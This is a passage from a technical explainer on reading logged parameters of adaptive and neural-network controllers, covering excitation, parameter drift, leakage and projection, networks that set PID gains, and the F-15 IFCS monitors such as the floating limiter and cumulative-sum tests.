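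A constant instruction of r = 1 would be enough to identify a single gain. The reactor would settle at x = 1, the condition would hold and k would converge to 2. A constant instruction would not be enough if the command were −kx + lr, with l also adapting. At x = r = 1, the temperature holds steady whenever k is 1 more than l, so k = 2 and l = 1 give the same data as k = 5 and l = 4. The instruction has to vary for the data to distinguish them.

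Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, simulated a system with six unknown parameters. Identifying them requires an input with at least three sine waves of different frequencies, and with only two, the estimates never reached the true values. The error in predicting the next output goes to zero whether or not the input is exciting, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the parameter estimates are correct. Steady estimates are not evidence of this either, because *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) proves that, for a class of systems with random noise, the estimates settle without any excitation, though probably at a false value.

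Excitation can keep the gain accurate, but it worsens control. If the operator sets r = sin t for this purpose, the reactor's temperature swings by about 0.7 degrees either side of the value it should hold. Jacklin describes the same trade-off in aircraft, where an added excitation signal improves learning but worsens steady control. Engineers can instead switch learning off when the error is small, but Jacklin notes that the effect is hard to verify analytically.

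Oveissi and Goel propose probing that fades. The controller adds random noise to its command with amplitude

σ = σ<sub>0</sub>(p/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

where p is the estimator's own measure of its largest remaining uncertainty, the subscript 0 marks starting values, and β lies between 0 and 1. The amplitude shrinks more slowly than the uncertainty, so probing does not stop too soon. In the simulation, both this law and constant noise brought the estimates to the true values, but only the new law's noise died away. The proof assumes a stable plant with constant parameters and exact measurements. Under this law p never increases, so if the plant changes a month later, the probing does not resume. Earlier schemes keep a small amount of noise for that reason.

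The uncertainty measure is worth logging along with the parameters. If an operator has not logged it, an auditor who has the signals in φ can compute the integral above to see which combinations of parameters the data could have determined.

### Using recorded data instead

Calculating a = 1 from a single moment required no continuing excitation. Several recent methods build on this idea and require a signal to be exciting only once. *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026) distinguishes excitation over one finite interval from persistent excitation, which the classical gradient law needs to converge exponentially.

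*Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (Wang, Baldi and van Waarde, 2026) applies the idea to controllers that make a plant follow a reference model. The controller stores samples of the plant's states and commands, some recorded before the run and some early in it. The adaptation law moves the gains towards the solution of an equation whose coefficients come from these samples. Because the controller keeps the samples, the gains continue to converge after the plant has settled. Without noise, they reach values that make the plant match the reference model exactly, even if the data are too poor to identify the plant completely.

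With noise, a mismatch remains, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for it. The mismatch is larger when the signal is weaker. Suppose an unseen disturbance was heating the reactor by 0.1 degrees a second when the controller took its sample. At x = 1, the calculation gives a = 1.1 and a gain of 2.1, which is nearly right, but at x = 0.1 it gives a = 2 and a gain of 3. The mismatch can leave the system unstable, so Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the ratio of noise to signal, below which the final gains are sure to keep the system stable.

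This makes the recorded gain much more informative, provided the operator also keeps the stored samples. An auditor can use the samples to calculate where the gains should settle and compare the result with the trace. The auditor still needs a bound on the noise, which nobody measures directly. The guarantee also assumes that the plant stays the same. If the reactor changes after the last sample, the stored data describe the old reactor, and the gains converge to values that suited it.

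### How noise makes a gain drift

So far the temperature sensor has been exact. Suppose instead that it adds fast random noise n with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, while the reactor sits at its target with r = 0. The adaptation law uses the sensor reading for both the error and the state, so it multiplies the noise by itself:

k′ = n²

Positive and negative noise both raise the gain, at first by an average of 0.01 per second. After 100 seconds the gain is about 1 higher, although the reactor has not changed. This effect is called parameter drift. An auditor who treated the gain as a measurement would wrongly conclude that *a* had doubled.

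The temperature shows little sign of the problem at first, because a higher gain initially keeps it at least as steady. But real controllers act with some delay. If this one updates its command ten times a second, a gain above about 20 makes each correction overshoot by more than the deviation it was meant to remove. Drift would take the gain from 2.41 to that level in less than half an hour. The temperature would then oscillate more and more widely, and because k′ is never negative here, the oscillation would increase the gain further.

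In other adaptive systems, the large errors bring the parameters back to safe values, the plant settles, and the drift starts again. Annaswamy and Fradkov use the term "bursting" for these short periods of large tracking error, and report that they can occur when a system has disturbances but lacks persistent excitation.

Excitation that is strong enough relative to the disturbance prevents drift. If r = sin t, the noise still pushes the reactor's gain upwards, but a gain above 2 now causes a tracking error that pushes it back down, and it settles near 2.1. The drawback for the operator is the 0.7-degree swing in temperature.

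### How the remedies change the meaning of a trace

Engineers more often prevent drift by changing the adaptation law. Wang and colleagues list dead zones, leakage and projection among the standard methods. Each changes what a reader can infer from a trace.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the measured error is small. With a threshold of 0.3 degrees, three times the standard deviation of the noise, only rare extreme readings trigger adaptation. If the noise follows a bell curve, the drift falls to about 3 percent of its former rate, or roughly 1 an hour. A constant gain then means that the measured error has mostly stayed below the threshold. The plant may have changed in ways that cause only small errors, and the trace would not show it.

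Leakage adds a term that steadily pulls the parameter towards a chosen value. With a leak towards zero, the reactor's law becomes

k′ = γex − λk

With λ at 0.01, the leak lowers the gain by 1 percent each second. In the run that starts 1 degree too hot with an exact sensor, the gain rises to about 2.4 and the temperature returns to its target. The leak then lowers the gain until it is below 1, too weak to hold the reactor. About three and a half minutes into the run, the temperature surges by roughly 0.7 degrees with no outside disturbance. The surge raises the gain, the leak lowers it again, and smaller surges follow until the gain settles at 1 with the reactor permanently 0.1 degrees off target. A reader who did not know about the leak might mistake each surge for a fault in the plant.

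How to interpret a recorded gain depends on its resting value. The Artemis I rocket's control law leaks towards 1 rather than 0. Its gains stayed close to 1, which shows that little pushed them away from the resting value, but not that 1 was the best gain.

Projection keeps the parameters inside a permitted range by discarding the outward part of any update that would take a parameter past the edge. With an upper limit of 5 and the original noise, the reactor's gain would drift from 2.41 to the limit in a little over four minutes and then stay close to it. The flat stretch in the log would reflect the designers' choice of limit, as it did when the heating gain stayed at its lower limit of 15.

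### Why distances between network weights mislead

The reactor has one matching gain, even if the controller does not find it, but in a neural network many different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with one hidden unit might multiply its input by a weight w<sub>1</sub>, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply the result by a second weight w<sub>2</sub>. With weights of 2 and 3, it multiplies every positive input by 6 and outputs zero for all other inputs. Weights of 6 and 1 produce the same outputs, although the Euclidean distance between the two pairs is about 4.5.

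A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on the output. Weights of 0.01 and 600 again multiply positive inputs by 6, but raising the first weight by 0.01 doubles every positive output. An alarm based on how far the weights move would miss this change and go off at the harmless one.

Larger networks have further symmetries. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so ten hidden units in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders. This matters most when an auditor compares separately trained networks, since units rarely exchange roles during a single run. Rescaling, however, can occur within a run. Many learning rules include weight decay, which acts like leakage, shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If two weights start at 6 and 1, decay can move both towards 2.45 while the training data keep their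 product near 6. The log would then show large changes in the weights even though the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

Engineers can make a better comparison by running the network on the same test inputs before and after a change and measuring how much the outputs differ. Saved checkpoints are enough for this, without a log of every weight. The result covers only the inputs tested, so the set should include rare and dangerous conditions as well as ordinary ones.

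Some designs avoid most of the problem by adapting only the last layer. The adapting weights then multiply the outputs of the fixed earlier layers, much as ordinary gains would. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this also makes stability proofs manageable. Fixing the earlier layers rules out rescaling or reordering the hidden units, but the last layer's weights still need persistent excitation to reach unique values. In 2021, Annaswamy and Fradkov knew of no analytical guarantee that the weights converge at all when every layer adapts.

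### Whether an alarm needs true values

An alarm based on logged parameters may work even if their values do not describe the plant. If healthy runs always produce similar traces, an unusual trace is a sign of trouble. On the Artemis I flight, for example, the unusually active roll gain was one sign of the bearing friction, although the gain did not measure friction.

An operator can also detect a fault in the reactor by repeating the same test. Suppose that before each shift the operator resets the gain to 0 and heats the reactor by exactly 1 degree. If the reactor is healthy, the gain always ends at 2.41. If a fault raises the parameter a from 1 to 1.5, the gain ends at 3.30. These values differ from the matching gains, which are 2 for the healthy reactor and 2.5 for the faulty one, but the operator can still detect the fault from the change in the final gain.

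In normal operation the disturbances vary, and the gain varies with them. A healthy reactor that starts 2.07 degrees too hot also ends with a gain of 3.30, so an alarm based only on the final gain could not distinguish a larger disturbance from a fault. The alarm must be adjusted for the size of the disturbance and, if the sensor is noisy, for how long the gain has had to drift. When the logged values are network weights, even healthy runs may have dissimilar logs, because two networks with very different weights can behave alike.

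A fault can also leave the trace unchanged. Suppose the gain has settled at 4.16 and the reactor is exactly at its target. If a then rises from 1 to 3, the gain is still high enough to hold the temperature, so no error appears and the gain stays the same. But the reactor would now recover from a small disturbance at just over a third of its former rate. A deliberate push of 1 degree would expose the change, because the gain would rise by 0.37 instead of 0.15, but the operator would have to disturb a reactor that appeared to be running well.

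## When a neural network sets the parameters

The reactor's gain followed a one-line adaptation law, so a reader of its log could work out why the gain had changed. In some newer controllers, a trained network with fixed weights sets a few named parameters, such as gains, and a simple, known controller uses them to compute the command. An auditor can check that computation with a short formula, but it is much harder to explain why the network produced those parameter values.

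### A fish-like robot with six gains

*Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (Chivkula, Loya and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a swimming robot 25 centimetres long. A rotor swinging back and forth inside the robot's head drives it forward, and a small rudder steers it.

The simple controller in this robot is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes a command u from an error e in three parts:

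u = K<sub>p</sub>e + K<sub>i</sub>∫e dt + K<sub>d</sub> de/dt

The second part keeps growing while an error persists, so it can remove a small offset that the first part would leave. The third part depends on how fast the error is changing and usually damps the response. K<sub>p</sub>, K<sub>i</sub> and K<sub>d</sub> are the gains.

The robot has two such loops, one for heading and one for speed. At each time step, the network receives six numbers: the robot's heading, its forward speed, the desired speed, the heading error, the speed error and the distance from the path. These pass through three hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 units, with about 26,000 weights in all, and six numbers come out. A squashing function keeps each output between −1 and 1, and a fixed scaling turns it into a gain within a set range:

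| Loop | K<sub>p</sub> | K<sub>i</sub> | K<sub>d</sub> | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Rudder angle |
| Speed | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | Throttle, from 0 to 1 |

A limiter then restricts how fast the rudder can turn, and a fixed formula converts the throttle into the size and frequency of the rotor's swings.

Chivkula and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation. The training program ran the simulated robot for 15 steps at a time, then calculated how a small change in each weight would have altered the total loss through its effect on the gains, the commands and the robot's motion. The loss included the tracking errors and penalties for large gains and rapid changes in them.

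They then ran the trained network on the real robot in a pool, where it followed paths shaped like the letters I, R, O and S at four speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres a second. On the nearly straight I, the root-mean-square distance from the path stayed below 2 centimetres. On the other letters it was 8 to 12 centimetres at the lowest speed and 2 to 5 centimetres at the highest. Twelve centimetres is about half the robot's length. Speed errors ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 centimetres a second.

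The robot could follow the paths, but the paper reports no run with fixed gains, so it is unclear whether varying the gains helped. On a wavy path in simulation, the gains stayed close to their averages, and in the pool the speed gains hardly changed.

### What the gain trace explains

Suppose the robot's heading is 10 degrees off, the error has added up to 20 degree-seconds, and it is shrinking by 5 degrees a second. With gains of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, the heading loop computes 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 degrees of rudder. A reader with the errors and the gains can repeat this calculation exactly and see how much each term contributed. If the rudder moved only 6 degrees, the cause lies after the PID formula, in the limiter or the rudder's motor.

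Whether a controller multiplies by K<sub>i</sub> before or after adding up the errors affects the command only if K<sub>i</sub> changes. The fish robot multiplies the whole accumulated error by K<sub>i</sub>. If the network raises K<sub>i</sub> from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example, the command jumps from 10 to 14 degrees, although the error is the same. If the controller instead multiplied each new error by K<sub>i</sub> before adding it to the total, past errors would keep their old weight and the command would not jump. The version field in the record shows which method was in use.

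None of this explains why the network output 0.4 rather than 0.2. On the wavy path, the proportional and integral gains rose in the bends, while the derivative gain fell slightly. Chivkula and colleagues suggest that weaker damping let the robot turn more freely. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the plots and did not test it, for example by holding the derivative gain constant. They also conclude that the network adapts directly to the path's shape, but none of its six inputs measures curvature, so it can respond to a bend only through the heading and errors that come with it.

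The trace can help test such explanations. Path errors were larger at low speed, and Chivkula and colleagues propose that the network steers more cautiously there because hard steering slows the robot down. If so, the steering gains should be lower at 0.1 metres a second than at 0.25. Readers cannot check this because the gain plots from the pool cover only 0.2 metres a second.

Sometimes the inputs explain a puzzling change in the gains. While the simulated robot swam in a circle, its gains were almost constant except for a small jump after about 7.5 seconds. Neither the robot nor the path had changed. The software stores angles between −180 and 180 degrees, and at that moment the heading crossed from one end of the range to the other, so the network received a very different number for almost the same direction. A reader with only the gain trace might have looked for a fault in the plant.

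This network has no memory, so the same six inputs always produce the same gains. An auditor who has the weights can therefore go further by testing ten values of each input, which makes a million combinations that an ordinary computer can run quickly. The results show which gains the network would output in almost any situation and whether any of them look dangerous. They do not explain why the network outputs those gains, but a safety reviewer may not need to know.

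The ranges in the table also offer some protection, since no input can push a gain outside them, but they do not guarantee stability. A plant that is stable with every fixed set of gains in the permitted ranges can still become unstable if a network switches between sets quickly.

### More gains, and a comparison with fixed ones

*MetaTune* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the fish robot lacks, though only in simulation. Its network sets 18 gains for a quadrotor 20 times a second. Twelve belong to the flight controller and six to an observer, a program that estimates the drone's state and the outside forces acting on it.

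Peng and colleagues compared the network with a single set of gains, tuned by the same mathematical method, on three flight paths at three speeds and three levels of wind. At 2 metres a second, the fixed gains tracked the path better in eight of the nine cases. At 3 and 4 metres a second, the network tracked it better in all 18 cases, and the drone with fixed gains crashed in two of them. When both drones completed the flight at these higher speeds, the network reduced the error by about 13 percent on average. They claim a reduction of about 40 percent in the most extreme conditions, but the largest reduction in their table of results is 24 percent.

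The low-speed result matters to an auditor because it means varying the gains can make control slightly worse in mild conditions. Peng and colleagues suggest that each change of gain disturbs the drone a little, while the fixed gains already suit slow flight.

This trace is harder to read than the fish robot's. The flight controller acts on the observer's estimates, so recomputing a command requires those estimates as well as the gains. The network's inputs include the current time, so its gains may change even when nothing else does. Peng and colleagues also note that different combinations of gains can produce similar flights, another case of parameters that the data do not determine. Their training method weakens updates that move between such combinations, to keep the gains from drifting without benefit.

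### Three weights that are the gains

Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, remove the separate network. They start from the classical result that a digital PID controller is itself a small recurrent network. Its memory holds two numbers, the accumulated error I and the previous error, and three weights turn these and the present error into the command:

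u<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>1</sub>I<sub>t−1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>e<sub>t−1</sub> + c<sub>0</sub>e<sub>t</sub>

If Δ is the time between steps, the gains are

K<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>d</sub> = −Δc<sub>2</sub>, K<sub>p</sub> = c<sub>0</sub> − Δc<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the gains of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 from the rudder example correspond to weights of c<sub>0</sub> = 4.82, c<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and c<sub>2</sub> = −4. The current error is 10 degrees, the earlier total is 19 degree-seconds and the previous error is 10.5 degrees, so the network computes 4.82 × 10 + 0.2 × 19 − 4 × 10.5, which again gives 10 degrees. The weights differ from the gains, but anyone who knows the step length Δ can convert one set into the other exactly.

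An auditor of this design can also explain why the gains have their values. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues train the three weights to minimise the expected cost of a single time step over a fixed range of starting states. Under their assumptions, which include starting states varied enough to distinguish the three error signals, exactly one set of gains minimises this cost, and training reaches it from any starting point. An auditor who has the cost, the states and a model of the plant can therefore recompute the gains. The fish robot's 26,000 weights have no comparable derivation. However, the result covers only one time step, and the gains that are best for one step may not be best, or even stable, over a long run.

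Félix-Arredondo and colleagues then ask what a larger network would add. They extend the PID with a residual, a second path whose output the controller adds to the PID command. In a nonlinear example, the best controller of any kind would have a one-step cost 5.88 percent lower than the best PID's.

For long runs, a PID controller extended with a recurrent residual was tested on three families of simulated plants and compared with the best PID found by a very large search. When the PID part started from generic gains, the extended controller missed the planned target of a 5 percent improvement in all three families and did worse than the best PID in two. When it started from the best PID, it lowered the cost by 3.5, 3.5 and 1.9 percent. A later check suggests that most of this reduction came from the recurrent part in two of the families and from further tuning of the three gains in the third.

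The residual improves performance only slightly, and it makes the controller harder to interpret. The three gains and the errors no longer fully determine the command, because the residual adds a part that comes from a network with its own memory. The 3.5 percent improvement does not indicate how large this part is, since a residual can supply much of the command and still change the cost very little.

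### How behaviour escapes the named parameters

Engineers often add a residual or some other bypass around a simple controller, because it lets the system do things that the simple formula cannot. The gain trace then looks as complete as before, although it no longer accounts for everything the system does. If the record also contains the command, a reader can measure the gap. Let u be the command before any limiter, and let u<sub>g</sub> be the command recomputed from the logged gains. Over a run, the share that the gains account for is

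share = 1 − Σ(u − u<sub>g</sub>)² / Σu²

Suppose four commands were 10, 20, −10 and −20 degrees, and the gains give 10, 15, −10 and −15. The squared differences add up to 50 and the squared commands to 1,000, so the share is 1 − 50/1,000, or 95 percent. The share can fall below zero if the two paths mostly cancel. If the gains give 10 degrees and the residual gives −9, the command is 1 degree, and the gains alone predict it very poorly.

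An average over a long run can hide a brief but large contribution from the residual. Suppose the gains produce about 10 degrees in each of 10,000 commands, and the residual adds 30 degrees to one of them and nothing to the rest. The gains' share is still more than 99.9 percent, even though the residual supplied three quarters of the most extreme command in the log. Reporting the largest difference along with the share, and calculating both separately for unusual conditions, makes such cases easier to find. Designers can also cap the residual's output, so that the unexplained part of the command never exceeds a known size.

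The residual may also produce output that the PID part could have produced. Suppose K<sub>p</sub> is 0.8, the other gains are zero, and the residual outputs −0.3 times the error. The system behaves exactly like a controller with a proportional gain of 0.5, but the log contains 0.8, and the share is only 64 percent. An auditor can correct for this by finding the weighted sum of the three PID signals that best fits the residual's output and adding its weights to the logged gains. The remainder is behaviour that no fixed PID gains could produce. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues build this separation into their one-step theory by making the residual uncorrelated with the PID signals, so the gains keep their values when the residual is added. This guarantee depends on a fixed range of states, but in a long run the controller's own actions determine which states occur.

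Even without a bypass, the named parameters can be uninformative if the network changes them fast enough. Suppose the heading error stays at 20 degrees, and the network has learned to produce 15 degrees of rudder now and 5 degrees at the next step. With the other two gains at zero, it can set K<sub>p</sub> to 0.75 and then to 0.25. The gains fully account for both commands, but a reader learns no more from them than from the commands themselves.

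To detect this, an auditor can recompute the commands with each gain held at its average for the run. If the result stays close to the actual commands, the system mostly behaves like an ordinary PID controller, and a few numbers describe it well. If not, explaining the commands requires examining the network. The fish robot's speed loop would probably pass this test, because its gains barely changed in the pool. The training penalty on rapid gain changes therefore makes the log easier to interpret, in addition to helping the robot.

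### Controllers that set the parameters of learning

The same design appears in machine learning, where the plant is a training run and the parameters are hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns. *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. Every ten training steps, a small network received a few measurements, such as the training loss and the validation loss, and output a multiplier for the learning rate. It was tested with two types of network on two collections of small images, and it matched or beat the best of a set of fixed schedules in all four cases. The largest gain in accuracy was from 74 to 82 percent, and the other three were below one percentage point. In two cases, it raised the learning rate first and then lowered it, a pattern that engineers often choose by hand. A reader can recognise this pattern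 in the trace without knowing why the network produced it.

*HyperController* (Gornet, Kantaros and Sinopoli, 2025) uses a method much simpler than a neural network to set four hyperparameters during reinforcement learning, including the learning rate and the batch size. It divides the range of each hyperparameter into a modest number of candidate values. The reward for a choice is the change in the score of the network being trained. In the version that worked best, the program predicts the next reward for each candidate by multiplying the last reward by a learned coefficient, then picks the candidate with the highest prediction.

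The program keeps a separate coefficient for every pair of previous value and candidate value. Suppose the coefficients for two learning rates are 0.8 and 0.5. If the last reward was 10, the predictions are 8 and 5, and the program picks the first. If the last reward was −10, the predictions are −8 and −5, and it picks the second. An auditor can therefore fully explain each choice from a log of the coefficients and rewards, but can't establish from that log that the coefficients are right. The program handles each hyperparameter separately but uses the same reward for all four, so a good result from a new batch size may also raise the coefficient of whichever learning rate was in use.

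Gornet and colleagues compared the program with five alternatives on five simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. It achieved the highest median reward on four. Its calculations took less than 0.1 minutes over 1,000 rounds of training, while the two methods that build a fuller statistical model of past results took more than 10 minutes. Those two did better on the fifth task, balancing a double pendulum. The proven limit on the program's total shortfall grows faster than the number of rounds, so it gives little assurance of good performance. Still, the experiments suggest that a readable controller of learning can perform well.

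### Replacing the network with a written rule

If a network works well, engineers can try to write down what it does as a short rule. Nguyen, Le and colleagues did this in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a program that searches for a hidden string of n bits. The program keeps one candidate string, and its score f is the number of correct bits. In each round, it makes mutated copies, picks the best and crosses it with the original to produce a second batch. It keeps the best result if that is at least as good as the original.

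Four parameters govern a round: the number of mutated copies, a coefficient for the mutation rate, the number of crossed strings and a coefficient for how strongly crossing favours the mutant. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network for each of several string lengths to choose all four from the current score. They plotted its choices against the score and wrote a rule by hand that followed the main patterns. An automatic tuning program then adjusted the numbers in the rule:

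| Parameter | Rule written by hand | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated copies | 1 until 95% of bits are correct, then √(n/(n − f)) | Switch at 95.96% |
| Mutation coefficient | 0.001 until 95%, then 1 | 0.00104 until 95.90% |
| Crossed strings | 2√(n/(n − f)) | 4.89√(n/(n − f)) |
| Crossing coefficient | 1 | 1 |

With 990 of 1,000 bits correct, the square root is 10, so the algorithm creates 10 mutated copies and 20 crossed strings under the handwritten rule, compared with 10 mutated copies and about 49 crossed strings under the tuned rule.

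Nguyen and colleagues measured performance by the average number of strings the program had to score, divided by n. An earlier theoretical rule needed about 6.9, and the best earlier tuned policy about 5.8. The networks needed between 5.0 and 5.4 for strings of 1,000 to 2,000 bits. The handwritten rule extracted from the networks did at least as well, at about 5.0, and the tuned rule did better, at about 4.7. Both rules kept their advantage over the earlier policies on strings of up to 40,000 bits.

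The rule improved partly because it is not a faithful copy of the network. For some string lengths, the network used a high mutation coefficient early in the search, but Nguyen and colleagues left this out because the rule worked better without it. They also fixed the crossing coefficient at 1 because the network's choices for it showed no clear pattern. The tuned factor of 4.89 is far from the factor of 2 in the plots. An operator who keeps running the network therefore cannot use the rule to explain what the network did, and would have to run the rule instead to benefit from its clarity.

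The method also depended on the network having a single input, which let Nguyen and colleagues see each network's entire policy as four curves. The fish robot's gains depend on six inputs, so writing a rule from plots would be much harder.

Plotting the parameters also revealed a failure that was only partly visible in the performance results. A second training method, PPO, beat the rule from theory on strings of 100 and 200 bits, and its learning curves eventually levelled off. But the network had stopped responding to the state of the search. Its best policies used one mutated copy, one crossed string and the same mutation coefficient at every score. On strings of 2,000 bits, PPO did worse than the rule from theory, needing about 8.3 against 6.7.

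### What an entropy curve leaves out

In some systems, the controller sets so little of the behaviour that even a perfect log of its choices leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a small controller to the training of language models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer. When the model finishes a sentence and is unsure how to continue, the controller picks a word such as "Wait" and raises its probability to 50 percent, to make the model try more varied lines of reasoning. Even when the model uses the suggested word, it writes the rest of the text itself. A log should also record which word the model used, because it is likely to be a different one half the time.

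The controller uses the model's entropy to determine when to act. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words. It is zero if one word is certain, and it grows as more words become likely. Entropy is easy to log, but high entropy does not always mean that the model is exploring widely. If "so" and "thus" are about equally likely, entropy is high at that word even if the argument continues in the same way after either.

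The experiments give two reasons not to rely on entropy alone. When Yang and colleagues removed the entropy threshold, so that the controller acted after every sentence, entropy rose during training while accuracy on test problems fell. At its best point in training, this version solved 62.1 percent of the problems with one answer per problem, compared with 65.6 percent for the full method at its best. Yang and colleagues also tested an existing method that rewards entropy directly, and its answers were less varied than those from ordinary training, both in their wording and in the equations they used. The full method's answers were more varied than those from either of these two methods.

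Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about another internal signal, a bonus for reasoning that makes the model's answer more predictable. Wrong answers can also receive this bonus because it does not depend on correctness. When they gave it to all answers instead of only to correct ones that contained a suggested word, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 64.6 percent. Anyone who monitors such a run through its entropy therefore also needs to regularly sample answers, check whether they are correct and compare them with one another.

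## Detecting trouble while the system runs

A program that monitors a controller during a run can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and adjusting it to make one of these mistakes rarer usually makes the other more common. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms because the checks are so frequent. A monitor that checks a controller 20 times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks produces 72 false alarms an hour.

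NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System is a well-documented case. Its engineers published the limits they set, the monitors that researchers proposed and the flight results.

### What the F-15 learned in flight

NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes two generations of learning software from a project to help a pilot keep control after damage, such as a jammed tail surface. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wings.

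The first generation learned how the aircraft responded to its controls. A network trained on wind-tunnel data supplied the expected values of the stability and control derivatives, which describe, for example, how strongly the nose pitches for each degree of tail movement. Another program estimated the same values from measurements in flight. A Dynamic Cell Structure network learned the differences between the two estimates, and the controller used the corrected values. Flights in 1999 tested only the pre-trained network. AVweb's *"Thinking" Aircraft Passes Test* reported on test flights in which the system identified and stored the aircraft's characteristics.

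The second generation did not estimate these numbers. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, that learned corrections to the controller's commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of a few signals. The pitch network had seven weights, labelled WQ1 to WQ7. WQ7, for example, multiplied the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Eighty times a second, the software updated the weights by the law

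W′ = −G(UB + L|U|W)

Here U is the error signal, B is the list of inputs, and G and L are constants. The first term adjusts each weight to reduce the error. The second is a form of leakage that acts only while there is an error, so the weights stop changing once the error is gone. Dead zones blocked small errors, and fixed limits bounded most of the weights.

The networks ran on a research computer with no backup, so the main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, needed monitors that could shut the networks out.

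### Fixed limits and a limit that moves

The simplest monitor compares each value with a preset minimum and maximum. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) lists the limits for the second-generation flights. For example, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, and the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. If any value left its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws.

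These limits did not protect the aircraft from a hardover, a fault in which the network suddenly commands a large control movement and holds it. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor did not disengage the network because the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, although Larson and colleagues judged the aircraft's response unacceptable.

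A limit on the rate of change reacts sooner, but a strict one would also block the large, rapid corrections that the network has to make after real damage. The engineers therefore used a floating limiter, a window that follows the network's command but can move only slowly. Inside the window, the command can change at any rate. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the conventional control laws take over.

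In an example with round numbers, the command starts at 0, the window extends 50 units to either side and moves by at most 50 units a second, and the timer runs for 0.1 seconds. If a fault sends the command to 300, the limiter passes only 50 at first and 55 a tenth of a second later, when it disengages the network. If the command instead climbs steadily at 40 units a second, as it might while the aircraft settles into a new balance, the window keeps up and the limiter doesn't intervene.

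In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, which combined a hardover with a canard failure, the peak was about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. The predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it.

The limiter depended on information it would not have in a real accident. Its window had to be tight before the failure, looser for the next few seconds and different again afterwards, and the engineers set its speed separately for each type and size of failure. They could do this because the pilot chose the failure from a menu. With real damage, the software would first have to identify the failure. Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network within a few time steps in simulations of the most severe failures.

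### Adding up small deviations

Limits on value and rate both miss a small change that persists. The cumulative-sum test catches such changes by adding them up. It first converts each value to z, the number of standard deviations by which the value exceeds its average in healthy runs. It then computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when S reaches 5. Subtracting 0.5 each time cancels ordinary small deviations, and the floor at zero prevents a run of low values from masking a later rise.

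The method suits the reactor whose operator resets the gain before each shift, heats the reactor by 1 degree and notes where the gain settles. In a healthy reactor, the gain settles at 2.41 on average. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 and a fault raises the average to 2.71, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Without noise, each test adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum, which sets off the alarm at the fifth test. A fixed limit of three standard deviations, at 3.01, would usually miss the fault. If the fault raises the average only to 2.49, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations. Again without noise, each test would lower the sum by 0.1, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never goes off.

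Noise changes both results. An occasional high reading can start the sum climbing, so the shift of 0.4 does cause an alarm, after about 60 tests on average. A healthy reactor also causes a false alarm about every 900 tests, or once in ten months at three tests a day.

At 100 samples a second, the same settings would cause a false alarm about every nine seconds. Raising the threshold from 5 to 15 lengthens that interval to more than two days, while the time to detect a steady shift of 1.5 grows from 5 samples to just 15. These estimates assume normally distributed noise that is independent between samples. An adapting gain breaks that assumption because each value starts from the previous one, so a single harmless disturbance can keep the gain high for many samples. The test is better applied to a quantity that doesn't depend on its own earlier values when the system is healthy, such as the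 difference between the plant's measured response and a prediction made one step earlier.

The formula responds only to increases, so detecting decreases requires a second sum with the sign of z reversed. The healthy average must also stay fixed. If the monitor keeps recalculating it from recent data, a slow drift moves the average too, and z stays close to zero.

### Unusual combinations

A separate test on each parameter can miss an abnormal combination. Suppose two gains range from 1 to 3 in healthy runs and are always equal. If one gain is 3 and the other is 1, each is within its range, but the pair is unlike anything in the healthy data. A novelty detector measures how far the whole set of values is from the sets it has already processed.

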